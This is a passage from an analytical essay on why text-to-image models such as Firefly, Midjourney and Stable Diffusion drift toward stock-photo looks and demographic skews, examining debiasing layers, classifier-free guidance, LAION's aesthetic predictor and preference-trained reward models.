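A rule designed to resemble the local population would produce mostly White patients for a user in Germany, whatever Adobe Stock contained. Wiegand and colleagues used eight computers, four browsers and 16 accounts to limit the influence of user data, but this would make no difference to a rule based on location if all the computers were in one country. The paper doesn't name the country. For the imaging staff, the rule could have used Australian or American population figures, depending on which member of Currie's team entered the prompts.

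Midjourney's results offer a rough check on whether the prompts about patients simply made every model draw whiter people. If they had, Midjourney should have followed the same pattern as Firefly. Instead, 78 per cent of its patients were White, while all its imaging staff and 96.1 per cent of its people with skin conditions had light skin. Some of the patients not counted as White may also have had light skin, so Midjourney's three results, unlike Firefly's, are compatible with no change.

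Alternatively, the detector may not have recognised "patient" as referring to a person, as it does "radiologist". In that case the layer never acted, and the 87 per cent White figure reflects what the model learned from its training data. That would lead to the opposite conclusion about the library.

The results for sex make this less likely. A layer that assigns gender without considering the disease would likely produce women with prostate cancer, and Wiegand and colleagues suggest that such a correction may have caused these images. Firefly's patients were also split almost evenly between men and women overall, whereas Mandiberg found that women appear in about two-thirds of stock pictures of individuals. But a model trained on few pictures captioned "haemophilia B" might also draw patients of either sex, and Midjourney made some of the same mistakes.

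A short formula shows how little the 87 per cent reveals about the library. Let q be the share of White people that the rule assigns in the auditors' country, t the share of pictures in which it takes effect, and d the share the model would draw without it. If the model follows the rule's instructions, the audit finds

tq + (1 − t)d

Only d, the share of White patients the model would draw without the rule, depends on the training pictures. Suppose Adobe's value for Germany, q, is 90 per cent. If the rule took effect in half the pictures (t = 0.5), d would be 84 per cent. If it took effect in nine pictures out of ten, d would be 60 per cent. Adobe doesn't publish t or q, so the audit can't determine d. Repeating the audit in a second country wouldn't help, because d cancels out of the difference between the two results, which is t(q₁ − q₂).

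### Prompts that the rule may miss

Prompts that don't set off the person detector would be more informative, since the picture would show the model's own default. In *firefly is incredibly biased to stereotypes*, sedesign (2025) typed "business work team" and got only men in power stances. The prompt contains no job title, so it may not have set off the detector. "Non-traditional work team" returned mostly Black women, smiling. If the layer acted on neither prompt, the model had learned that a business team is male unless the caption marks it as unusual, as the arithmetic of marked captions would predict.

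The forum post *DEI and Woke crap* (2025) reports a different pattern, in which prompts such as "country singer", "hard worker" and "rock star" always produced two Black men, a white woman and an Asian person. The only exception was "a terrible person", which produced four white men. Adobe may have exempted insulting prompts from the rule to avoid attaching the insult to a minority. If so, the four white men would reflect the model's default for "person", but the result could also be chance.

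Customers post these complaints when something looks wrong to them, so the complaints can't show how often it happens. Not all of them fit the regional rule. The user who got the explanation about location was a white European complaining that Firefly's groups were mostly people of colour, and another European user replied that they couldn't confirm this. In April 2026, defaultgkxdz8mmrrmz (2026) reported in *Your Firefly AI image generator is only generating images of Asian people* that nine out of ten people were Asian despite a request for a mix suited to Canada, and that every person was Asian when the request was for no Asian people. A reply pointed out that excluding a group by name can have the opposite effect.

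More recent research is of limited help with current versions of Firefly. Yee's *How accurate are AI-generated depictions of radiologists?* describes a Canadian study of 1,380 images and videos from eight models, including Firefly. The radiologists depicted were 73.8 per cent male and 79.7 per cent white. These figures combine all eight models, so one model could have shown mostly women even if the other seven showed mostly men. Getty's and Shutterstock's generators could provide a useful second comparison if the auditors knew whether those products also alter prompts.

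### Traits that the rule leaves alone

The audits can't establish who appears in Adobe Stock, or what ethnicities and genders Firefly would show without its debiasing layer. They are more useful for traits that the layer isn't known to adjust, such as body weight and the condition of a person's skin.

Raters judged 96 per cent of Firefly's patients to be of normal weight and 3 per cent to be overweight, compared with 32 per cent overweight in the general population. Obesity was one of the 27 conditions Firefly depicted and accounted for 80 of its 2,160 pictures, or 3.7 per cent. That is more than the share judged overweight, so some of the patients Firefly drew with obesity must not have looked overweight to the raters.

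Firefly, the model trained mainly on stock, depicted people as normal weight 96 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for Midjourney and Meta Imagine. On this evidence, its default is nearly the same as the other models', though Wiegand and colleagues caution that weight is hard to judge from a face. Stock may have contributed to the skew in all four models, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the rest of the web.

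Facial expressions are a weaker clue. In Firefly's images of patients with the study's 15 stigmatised diseases, such as depression and tuberculosis, women were less likely than men to have a neutral expression and more likely to look happy, sad, anxious or in pain. Even if the layer chose the patient's gender, the model supplied the expression, so this association probably came from its training. But the difference was small and was one of many the researchers tested, so it could be a coincidence.

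The clearest contrast is in the pictures of skin conditions. Two dermatology residents examined a random subset of 200 without knowing which condition each was meant to show. They judged that 22.5 per cent of Stable Diffusion's pictures, 22 per cent of ChatGPT-4o's and 12.2 per cent of Midjourney's showed the intended condition. Firefly, which came closest to the American population in skin tone, showed the intended condition in only 0.94 per cent of its pictures.

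One would expect this result if Firefly learned from stock, since a library made largely for advertisers would have plenty of clear skin and few recognisable rashes. Generally poor image quality is a less convincing explanation. Reviewers in the study of imaging staff rated 50.9 per cent of Firefly's pictures as inadequate or poor, compared with 86.0 per cent for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Yet Stable Diffusion had the best score for skin conditions, although the two studies may have used different versions of it. Adobe's safety filters could also have contributed, since Firefly refuses to depict some illnesses.

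Adobe has noticed something similar in the people Firefly generates. Its article on reducing bias describes newer pictures as "a move away from the 'perfect humans' trap". Stock photography could be the cause, since photographers choose attractive models, light them well and retouch the results. But Adobe doesn't say so, and an aesthetic predictor or preference training could also make generated people look too perfect.

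## Why do image models fall back on stock-like pictures?

The clear skin and good looks of Firefly's people are part of a broader style that viewers often recognise as stock photography. A typical picture of an engineer shows her in the middle of the frame, with her face and hard hat in sharp focus and the workshop behind her blurred. The light is soft and even, so her face has almost no shadows. She smiles or looks calmly confident. There are no loose cables or half-finished jobs, and a viewer recognises her as an engineer within a second.

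The evidence that image models favour a stock-like look is stronger for blurred backgrounds, saturated colours and prominent central subjects than for smiles and tidy rooms. *Generating an Image From 1,000 Words* (Gutflaish, Kachlon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open model FLUX does not consistently produce a sharp background even when the prompt asks for one. It also cites earlier work in which people comparing generated pictures tended to reward saturated colours and an excessive focus on central subjects. The evidence for smiles and tidy rooms comes more from individual examples, such as Kasaei and Rohban's neatly dressed child smiling outdoors.

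A product's default look can also change between versions. Meyer writes that Midjourney's version 5, released in March 2023, switched from an exaggerated illustration style to the look of generic stock photography. New training pictures, different later training or changed settings could have caused this.

### Seven hundred runs and twelve motifs

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, studied what two models produce when each works from the other's output. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, the captioning model LLaVA described the picture in up to 50 words, and Stable Diffusion XL drew a new picture from the description. The researchers used 100 starting prompts, chosen by software to differ in meaning as much as possible. They ran each prompt at seven settings of LLaVA's temperature,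 which controls how random its wording is, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

One run began with a prime minister reading strategy documents about a peace deal. The pictures moved on to people reading in a library, then to the library's architecture, and ended with a luxurious red room. Across all runs, the descriptions drifted quickly at first, and the change per round levelled off after about 20 rounds. The researchers grouped the 700 final descriptions by meaning and found that 12 groups fitted best. These include stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, city streets at night, palatial interiors and country villages, a result Hintze and colleagues call "visual elevator music".

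A control experiment combined four image models with four captioning models and ran each pair 40 times. The runs again ended in clusters of similar pictures. The choice of captioning model accounted for 13.6 per cent of the variation in how much descriptions changed between rounds, and the choice of image model for only 0.2 per cent. Neither figure measures how the choice of model affected which motif a run ended with. Three of the four image models belong to the Stable Diffusion family, so the control did little to vary the training pictures.

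Hintze and colleagues think the loops drift towards pictures that are highly probable in the training data, and that this data may contain too much stock photography, tourist imagery and other commercial material. They did not vary the training data, and suggest that others do so. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, Hintze says more broadly that what the training images have in common "is what we take pictures of", which would include holiday snaps as well as stock.

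The 12 motifs only partly match the stock look. Each has one legible idea, but a stormy lighthouse is not evenly lit, and none of the groups consists of smiling people in offices. The motifs are closer to wall calendar pictures than to company brochure photos. The wording of the experiment may have contributed to this difference, because the researchers asked LLaVA to describe every picture "in vivid, artistic terms", which could have added a little drama in each of the 100 rounds. The number 12 is approximate, because the sorting method produces as many groups as the researchers request, and they chose the point at which adding more stopped helping much.

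### When the model doesn't know the word

In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and Oppenlaender (2025) gave Midjourney 6.1 prompts that it probably couldn't interpret, including invented names, corrupted words, web addresses and Finnish words. They use "default image" to mean a whole picture that recurs in response to unrelated prompts, rather than a single attribute that a prompt leaves open. Two of the researchers sorted 440 pictures by eye and found ten default images. The Finnish word for horse, "hevonen", produced one of them.

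None of the ten default images looks much like stock. They are surreal and painterly, with women, birds, masks and plants that often merge into one another. The researchers nicknamed one that came up often "Lady-Birdhead". Midjourney produces these images when the prompt gives it almost nothing to work with, which suggests that the stock look comes from ordinary prompt words such as "family" or "meeting". Simonen and colleagues caution that another model, such as FLUX, could have more photographic default images.

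Every picture also started from the same random noise. Changing the noise made the same prompt produce different default images that shared only some motifs, so part of the sameness comes from the common starting point. With longer prompts, Midjourney mostly drew what the words it recognised described, and the default images disappeared.

### Pictures made to illustrate a phrase

If particular words produce the look, it may well come from the pictures that usually accompany those words. Meyer uses Jacob Birken's term "platform realism" for generated pictures that match their description, look plausible and resemble pictures people already know. Bruhn's idea that stock images couple a picture with a concept connects this look to the stock libraries, and Meyer similarly describes a stock photograph as "a legible text, dressed up as an image".

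A stock picture staged for the word "teamwork" might show several stacked hands, with the word in its caption. A rowing club's photograph of its crew also shows teamwork, but its caption is more likely to name the race. Among pictures with the word in their captions, those from stock libraries would look alike, while the rest would have little in common. During training, a network learns to use a caption only as far as it helps predict the picture. It would therefore learn to associate "teamwork" with stacked hands, and would learn little from the other pictures, mostly that the word can go with anything.

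Meyer supports the argument with theory and examples but does not test it. Meyer also does not claim that the libraries supply most of the training data, and names Wikipedia, Flickr, Pinterest and Shopify among the most important sources. One part of the argument would be fairly easy to check. LAION recorded a CLIP score for how well each picture on its list matches its text, so a researcher could check whether pairs from stock websites score higher than pairs from elsewhere. To show that a better match changes the output, a researcher would have to train one model with the stock pictures and another without them.

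The argument also doesn't explain why a common picture becomes the usual one, so something else must be involved. If stock supplies 20 per cent of the pictures captioned "teamwork", a model that faithfully reproduced its training data would draw stacked hands only about one time in five, however well they fit the word.

### Is the look an average?

One possible explanation is averaging. The artist Hito Steyerl's essay "Mean Images", which Meyer discusses, describes generated pictures as "statistical renderings". On this view, millions of photographs of sunny parks each contribute a tiny fraction to a generated park. The result keeps the features most of them share, such as grass, trees and blue sky, while their differences cancel out, leaving no litter, no recognisable statue and no particular town.

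Averaging the training pictures would make a model's output bland even for subjects that no stock library covers, which the explanation based on stock libraries doesn't predict. Averaging would produce a smile only if most of the people in the training pictures were smiling.

Generated faces are sharp, whereas the average of a thousand faces is a blur, so a finished picture can't literally be an average. At each step, the network's guess is an average of the clean pictures that fit the noisy one, but as the noise falls, fewer pictures fit and the guess becomes more specific. With a perfect network, litter would appear in generated parks about as often as in photographs of parks. The averaging account therefore needs something else that pulls pictures towards the middle of the distribution.

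### How guidance narrows the choice

Most image generators apply such a force deliberately. It is called classifier-free guidance, and Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced it as a way to trade variety for quality. At each step the program asks the network for two guesses at the clean picture, one with the prompt c and one with an empty prompt ∅. In the notation used earlier, where D is the network's guess from a noisy picture x, the program then uses

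D(x, σ, ∅) + γ · [D(x, σ, c) − D(x, σ, ∅)]

The part in square brackets is the change the prompt makes to the prediction, and the weight γ multiplies it. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, the network predicts a brightness of 50 without a prompt and 55 for "happy family". A weight of 5 raises the prediction to 75 at that step. The weight thus makes a slight tendency in the training pictures obvious in the generated ones.

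The effect on variety follows from Bayes' rule. If guidance worked exactly on the probabilities of whole pictures, the program would draw from a distribution proportional to

p(x) · p(c | x)^γ

where x is now a finished picture and p(c | x) is the chance that it would have the caption c. Raising that chance to a high power favours pictures that almost demand the caption over those that merely allow it. As *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) explains, this kind of sharpening suppresses the rarer kinds of picture that also fit the prompt.

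This closes the gap in the stock account. Let R be how many times more likely a stock picture is than another picture to have the caption "teamwork". Guidance then multiplies the odds of a stock picture by

R^(γ − 1)

If stock makes up 20 per cent of the pictures captioned "teamwork" and the weight is 7.5, the usual setting for Stable Diffusion XL, then an R of only 1.2 raises the share of stock-like pictures to 45 per cent. An R of 1.5 raises it to 78 per cent. These values of R are invented, but the example shows that a small advantage in matching the caption could matter more than a library's share of the data.

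The formula makes the result look more predictable than it is. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues, 2025) shows that guidance generally doesn't sample from the sharpened distribution, because a term that would push pictures apart is missing. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the approximation by solving a simplified case exactly. In that case, the pictures that fit a prompt form several clusters at equal distances from a common centre, while the network's distribution of unprompted pictures is a single broad cluster around that centre.

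Pfrommer and colleagues find that a higher weight moves each cluster away from the centre, which exaggerates whatever is distinctive about it. A higher weight also draws pictures towards a single point, the picture that the program would produce from zero noise. Zero noise is the middle of all the possible starting points. They prove that this concentration has a limit, and find both effects in large image models, though the concentration was modest. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) reports something similar from plots of generated samples, in which guidance removed the outliers and gathered the rest near the centre of the data. The averaging account is therefore partly right, but the averaging comes largely from a setting that the developer or user chooses.

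Guidance could also explain why the runs in the experiment by Hintze and colleagues settled on a dozen motifs. If LLaVA and Stable Diffusion XL had both reproduced the proportions of one shared dataset perfectly, passing pictures and descriptions back and forth would have been a form of Gibbs sampling. The first prompt would eventually stop affecting a run, but the run would keep changing and would produce each kind of picture about as often as it occurs in the data. If 1 per cent of the training pictures showed lighthouses, about seven of the 700 runs would end on one. The popularity of certain pictures in the training data therefore can't by itself make runs settle on a few motifs.

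The researchers varied LLaVA's temperature but kept the guidance weight at 7.5 in the main experiment. A weight that high would make it hard for a run to leave a motif once it had reached one. The longer runs are consistent with this. Scimex reports that in loops of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures sometimes switched to another generic motif after several hundred rounds. LLaVA could also have caused the narrowing by describing different pictures with the same phrases. Repeating the experiment with a weight of 1 would help to separate the two effects.

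Guidance can also explain Midjourney's default images, if Midjourney uses it as most generators do. When the network has learned almost nothing about a word, its predictions with and without the prompt are nearly the same, so guidance has little difference to amplify. The picture then depends mainly on the starting noise and on what the model tends to draw without a prompt. A familiar word such as "meeting" produces a larger difference, which guidance exaggerates.

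If guidance causes the stock-like look, lowering its weight should bring back variety without any change to the training data. Raising it should produce colours and features more extreme than those in the training pictures, and should narrow the range even for subjects that rarely appear in company brochures, such as dragons. If stock pictures in the training set are the cause, removing them should weaken the look at any given weight, especially for words like "teamwork" that stock customers search for. Both explanations could be true, since guidance doesn't add smiles or blurred backgrounds by itself and only exaggerates what the network has learned to associate with the prompt.

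Gutflaish and colleagues offer another reason why the look can persist even when a user asks for something else. Most captions don't mention lighting or depth of field, so training provides few examples that link those words to what they describe. Training on incomplete captions also teaches the network to rely on what is typical of its training images. A user who asks FLUX for a sharp background may be using words that rarely appeared in its training captions. The blurred background could have come from stock pictures or from any other collection of portraits.

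### Models trained only on licensed pictures

The closest thing to a test of the stock-photo explanation is a model trained without scraped pictures. Freepik's *F Lite* describes one that the stock library built with the AI company Fal.ai and released in April 2025. The two companies trained it from scratch on about 80 million pictures from Freepik's own collection.

Freepik writes that F Lite is especially strong in illustration and vector styles (flat drawings like those used for icons) and that this reflects its training data. This is good evidence that a library's contents shape a model's style, though not evidence for the photographic look described above. Stock libraries differ, and a model trained on one full of drawings will be good at drawings. A second version, F Lite Texture, produces richer textures but is less effective for vector images, so further work on the model moved it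 away from the library's speciality.

F Lite is weak at fine texture in photographs, anatomy, complicated scenes and written text. Freepik attributes these weaknesses mainly to limited computing power and data. Short prompts may also result in low-quality images, according to Freepik's *F Lite Model Card*. In *F Lite*, Ryu, Pengqi and colleagues (2025) recommend software that expands short prompts.

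F Lite's trouble with short prompts seems to count against the idea that stock pictures teach short phrases strongly, because a model trained only on stock pictures should do best with a prompt like "teamwork". But that assumes the pictures had short captions during training. If Freepik replaced the contributors' titles with long descriptions, F Lite would probably have the same trouble with short prompts as i1.

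The other main example is Bria, an Israeli company that trains image models on licensed pictures. According to Bria's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which the EU's AI Act requires, its model FIBO was trained on 479 million images from suppliers that include established image banks. The images come with releases, and the licences exclude public figures and harmful material. The data should therefore contain much of what makes stock pictures cheerful and anonymous.

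Gutflaish and colleagues, who built FIBO, show that it can still depart from the stock look. It drew a sharp background on request, which FLUX often failed to do. It also drew three people with different expressions in one scene: one screaming while holding a goose, one surprised, and one crying while holding two piglets. In a larger test, the researchers used software to describe 60 real photographs and other images in detail, then asked several models to recreate each one from its description alone. Human judges found FIBO's version closer to the original in 76.9 per cent of comparisons with FLUX, and FLUX's version closer in 8 per cent.

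The likely reason is FIBO's captions, which run to about 1,000 words and have fixed entries for expression, lighting, depth of field and composition. The model therefore learned how to draw each of these as a prompt specifies. (Gutflaish and colleagues report 120 million pictures with such captions, while Bria, in its summary, gives fewer than 100 million and says the rest have shorter ones.) A model trained on licensed data evidently doesn't have to produce smiles and blurred backgrounds. But these tests measure what FIBO does when a prompt describes those features, so they are weak evidence of its defaults.

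Some of FIBO's defaults also come from a language model, which Bria, like i1's developers, uses to expand short prompts before the image is generated. The user gets the expanded description along with the picture, so a researcher could count how often the description specifies a smile or a shallow depth of field, and see which choices came from the text and which from FIBO.

Both companies' models also differ from web-trained ones in other ways. F Lite and FIBO use ready-made text encoders that learned from web text. Bria ended FIBO's training with 3,000 hand-picked images and then preference training to improve how the model renders text in images. Both models also use guidance, with weights of 3 and 6 in F Lite's examples and 5 in FIBO's.

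The older Bria 3.2 would be better for testing defaults. Bria reports the same total of 479 million images for it, but the captions average no more than about 40 tokens, or roughly 30 words, so it should handle short prompts better. The European Open Source AI Index found no paper or preprint about the model, but researchers can download it and could test plain prompts at several guidance weights. If centred subjects, smiles and blurred backgrounds remained common at a weight of 1, guidance could not be their only cause.

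## Do aesthetic filters and preference training reinforce the archive or override it?

Guidance exaggerates what a model has learned, but people's ratings also influence what it learns. Aesthetic predictors and preference training both rely on these ratings, so they should strengthen the stock libraries' influence if raters like what stock customers buy, and could weaken it if they don't.

### How LAION built its aesthetic predictor

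LAION's aesthetic predictor is the best-documented example. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audits it and uses public records to reconstruct how LAION's founder, the German schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann, made it. CLIP turns a picture, without its caption, into a list of numbers, and a small network uses them to estimate how much people would like the picture on a scale from 1 to 10.

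Schuhmann trained the network on three sets of rated pictures:

| Set | Pictures | Who rated them | Average ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA: photographs from contests on the website DPChallenge | 255,530 | Users of the site | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions: generated pictures | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos: pictures from LAION-5B | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

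The people whose taste shaped the aesthetic filter were not choosing pictures for marketing material. Most of the photographs came from an English-language contest site between 2002 and 2012. The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4 per cent of the ratings for the generated pictures, and according to that set's documentation, their taste leans towards fantasy and the esoteric. Schuhmann chose how to combine the sets by looking at the results and following his own taste.

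Averaging the ratings also removed some useful information. DPChallenge users judged each photograph against a contest theme, and photographs entered under themes such as fear tended to score lower. A predictor trained on those scores may learn to mark down frightening pictures, even good ones. The AVA paper also reports that the photographs that divided voters most were often unconventional, but an average can't distinguish a picture that some people love and others hate from one that everybody finds mediocre.

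### Which websites pass the filter

LAION used the predictor to select pictures from LAION-5B. About 1.2 billion pictures with English captions scored at least 4.5, and about 625,000 of those, or one in 1,900, scored at least 6.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures selected this way. Researchers often use the 6.5 set to fine-tune models, and some consider a generated picture good if it scores at least 6.5.

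Taylor and colleagues compared the websites that hosted the pictures at each cut-off. Above the 4.5 cut-off, the 25 most common domains were mainly shopping sites, stock libraries such as Getty Images, and web hosts, and together they supplied about 36 per cent of the pictures. Above 6.5, the top 25 supplied about 52 per cent. Thirteen domains were on both lists, and most of the 12 new domains were sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble, SmugMug and 500px.

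The strictest filter brought in artists' portfolios, which counts against the idea that aesthetic filtering simply selects the stock look. If it did, stock libraries should become more prominent as the cut-off rises. The change may start at lower cut-offs, because in Baio and Willison's sample, which had a cut-off of 6, a seller of art prints already supplied more pictures than any stock library.

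However, the domain lists don't show that stock pictures do badly. Some of the 13 domains on both lists may be stock libraries, and Taylor and colleagues don't give the libraries' combined share at either cut-off. A photographer may also sell the same kind of picture through a personal site and a stock library.

### Whose captions pass the filter

To see who appears in the highest-scoring pictures, Taylor and colleagues searched the captions for words that describe groups of people. For each term they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance. For a term t, its standard form is

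PMI(t) = log [ p(t, 6.5+) / (p(t) · p(6.5+)) ]

Here p(t) is the share of all 1.2 billion captions that contain the term, p(6.5+) is the share of pictures that score at least 6.5, and p(t, 6.5+) is the share of pictures that score at least 6.5 and have the term in their captions. A PMI of zero means pictures with the term in their captions pass the 6.5 cut-off at the average rate. A positive value means they pass more often, and a negative value means they pass less often.

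Terms for women had the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) of all the groups. Captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were more likely to drop out. Captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians tended to stay in, while those mentioning Jews or Muslims tended to drop out. Terms for Asian and African people also did better than terms for Latino, Caucasian or European people.

PMI doesn't measure how many pictures each term appears with. "White" and the various forms of "Latino" both have a PMI of −0.95, but 9,617 captions above 6.5 contain "white" and only 26 contain a form of "Latino". Another 15,706 mention a woman or women, 102 use "gay", nine use "transgender" and none uses "non-binary". Fine-tuning a model on this set would therefore involve almost no pictures captioned as showing a transgender person.

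The low value for "Caucasian" doesn't mean that the predictor gives lower scores to pictures of white people. Taylor and colleagues point out that captions often leave whiteness unmentioned, so most pictures of white people would not count towards any of these terms. "White" is also a colour, so many of the 9,617 captions may describe a dress or a black-and-white photograph.

If the filter favours pictures of women, it could offset the effect of marking gender in captions. In the earlier example of 1,000 mechanics, 32 women and 630 men had captions that didn't state gender, so women made up 4.8 per cent of those pictures. Suppose that pictures of women pass the filter twice as often as pictures of men. The predictor scores the picture, not the caption, so this would apply to the unmarked pictures too, and women's share of them would rise to 9.2 per cent. That is close to the 10 per cent in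 the original collection, so the filter would nearly cancel the effect of marking. The factor of two is invented, however, and the high PMI for "woman" may partly reflect the kind of picture that gets such a caption. If people caption a woman's portrait "portrait of a woman" but a man's portrait with his name, a predictor that scores portraits highly would raise the PMI of "woman" without scoring women above men.

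### A taste for landscapes

Taylor and colleagues also ran the predictor on about 330,000 works of art that had reliable descriptions. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, only 177 scored 6.5 or more. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the museum's African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. In a second set, from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, landscapes, cityscapes and portraits made up 39 per cent of the pictures but 73 per cent of those above 6.5. The predictor gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, but to only one of 762 by Picasso.

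The images that the predictor scores highest, such as a Paris street or a Japanese mountain, have little in common with a stock photo of a smiling engineer in a bright workshop. They are closer to the lighthouses and country villages in the experiment by Hintze and colleagues. Like stock images, though, they show subjects that a viewer can recognise at once. The predictor gave none of the 4,968 abstract paintings in WikiArt a score of 6 or higher.

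These results apply to a single predictor from 2022. *LLaDA-Image* and *JoyAI-Image* used a different one, ArtiMuse, whose raters may have had other tastes.

### How preference training changes a model

In preference training, people first compare pictures generated from the same prompt and choose the one they like better. A reward model then learns to give the chosen picture the higher score, and the developer adjusts the generator so that its outputs score higher. In an idealised version, preference training changes the model's distribution p(x | c) into one proportional to

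p(x | c) · exp(r(x, c) / β)

where r(x, c) is the reward for picture x with prompt c, and β controls how closely the model must stay to its original behaviour. If pictures of women score higher than comparable pictures of men by an amount Δ, training multiplies the odds of a woman by exp(Δ/β). Suppose a model draws men 90 per cent of the time. A gap of only 0.1 with a β of 0.05 would multiply the odds of a woman by about 7.4 and reduce the share of men to 55 per cent.

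The formula for preference training still includes the original model's distribution, so the training can't simply replace what the model learned from stock pictures and the rest of the web. It makes some pictures the model could already produce more common and others rarer. If the original model never produces a picture of a transgender engineer at work, a high reward for such a picture makes no difference.

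### From human choices to videos

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced gender and ethnicity from people's choices between pictures to the finished videos. They looked for 42 actions, such as baking, driving and praying, in two public collections of such choices, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic. Where one picture showed a man and the other a woman, people more often chose the man for 18 of 26 actions in HPDv2, and the woman for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic. The preference for women could easily be chance, since 18 coin tosses give at least 11 heads about a quarter of the time.

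White people appeared in 43 per cent of the preferred pictures in HPDv2 and 40 per cent in Pick-a-Pic. Cai and colleagues read this as a strong preference for white people, but whether the figures show a preference depends on what share of the available pictures included white people. If 60 per cent did, people chose those pictures less often than chance would predict.

The researchers then tested reward models built from such choices. They generated pictures of men and women of seven ethnicities doing each action, and scored them against a prompt that mentioned only a "person" of that ethnicity. HPSv2.0, trained on HPDv2, scored men well above women. PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic, and HPSv2.1, whose training data are not public, scored women slightly higher. CLIP, the model from which all three started, also scored women slightly higher, and neither PickScore's nor HPSv2.1's average differed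 significantly from CLIP's. Only HPSv2.0 clearly acquired a new gender bias from its training.

Finally, Cai and colleagues used each reward model to tune the same video generator, which was derived from VideoCrafter-2. Three other AI models classified the apparent gender and ethnicity of the people in the videos, and their labels largely matched those of human checkers. The table converts the published bias scores into percentages. The last two rows come from a further experiment.

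| Reward model used for tuning | Score for men minus score for women (standard deviations) | Men in the videos | White people in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% | 88% |
| Built to favour men | +1.53 | 98% | – |
| Built to favour women | −0.74 | 65% | – |

The share of men comes from prompts that state ethnicity but not gender, and the share of white people from prompts that mention only "a person". When the paper's ethnicity scores are corrected for an inconsistent baseline, the share of white people stays close to 90 per cent with all three reward models. Cai and colleagues conclude instead that HPSv2.1 made the videos less dominated by white people. Their scores measure how far each group's share lies above or below an equal share, but the published scores add up only if an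 "equal share" means one half for some models and one fifth for others, depending on how many ethnic groups appeared in the videos. HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 did reduce variety, since Middle Eastern people were the only other group to appear after tuning with either.

For the last two rows, the researchers created the reward data themselves. They made 2.94 million pairs of pictures, each pair showing a man in one picture and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing in the other. In one version of the data they always labelled the man's picture as better, and in the other the woman's. Both versions also included about 540,000 ordinary pairs from HPDv2. Tuning with the reward model that favoured men produced videos with 98 per cent men, and tuning with the one that favoured women produced videos with 65 per cent men. Since the two versions differed only in which gender the labels favoured,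 this is good evidence that preference data can change who appears even when the training footage stays the same.

The size of the change is harder to predict. HPSv2.1 scored women only slightly above men, yet tuning with it reduced the share of men slightly more than tuning with the reward model built to favour women did. In T2V-Turbo-V1, another generator tuned partly with HPSv2.1, the share of men instead rose from 88 to 92 per cent. Its developers had also used two models that reward a match between video and text, which may have outweighed HPSv2.1. Auditing a reward model therefore can't replace auditing the generator tuned with it.

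### Why attractive people score higher

One reason for HPSv2.1's large effect may be that it rewards beauty. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank faces in sets of four. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs of celebrities. They compared only the real photographs in each set, so that flaws in the generated faces couldn't affect the result. Participants tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when the instructions asked them to judge image quality. This tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

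Reward models show the same pattern. Mannering and colleagues used software to alter 40 facial features one at a time, from hair colour to double chins, and checked how the scores changed. Attractiveness was the feature most strongly correlated with the score for four of the five models trained on human preferences, including HPSv2.1 (0.68) and PickScore (0.64). HPSv2.1 also gave lower scores to faces edited to look chubby, with a correlation of −0.58. Preference training could therefore help explain why generators rarely show overweight people, as in Wiegand and colleagues' pictures of patients, even if stock libraries played no part.

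The fifth model, ImageReward, had a weaker correlation of 0.30 with attractiveness. Its raters were told to judge fidelity, harmlessness and how well a picture matched its prompt, with little emphasis on personal taste. LAION's aesthetic predictor, included as a control, showed no clear pattern. It correlated most strongly with blond hair, followed by a pointy nose and earrings.

When Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1, the faces it produced became more attractive, younger and more often female. HPSv2.1 also led to more women in Cai and colleagues' videos, even though it did not score women much higher on average. The shift that Mannering and colleagues found may explain this result, but nobody has tested the connection.

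Optimizing an image for a preference score can override an explicit request. Mannering and colleagues prompted the image model PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face", then adjusted the starting noise of each picture to raise its score on HPSv2.1, which predicts human preferences. Average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. This procedure, called ReNO, optimizes each picture separately without changing the model, so ordinary preference training may have a weaker effect.

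*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the same procedure to examine race and sexualisation. Raising the PickScore of pictures increased the rate of sexual content by an average of 19 per cent for women and 7 per cent for men. When the researchers raised the HPS or ImageReward score of pictures of Black people, using prompts that didn't mention race, software classified more than 80 per cent of the results as white. In Cai and colleagues' videos, by contrast, HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 hardly changed the share of white people, but that share was already close to 90 per cent and had little room to rise.

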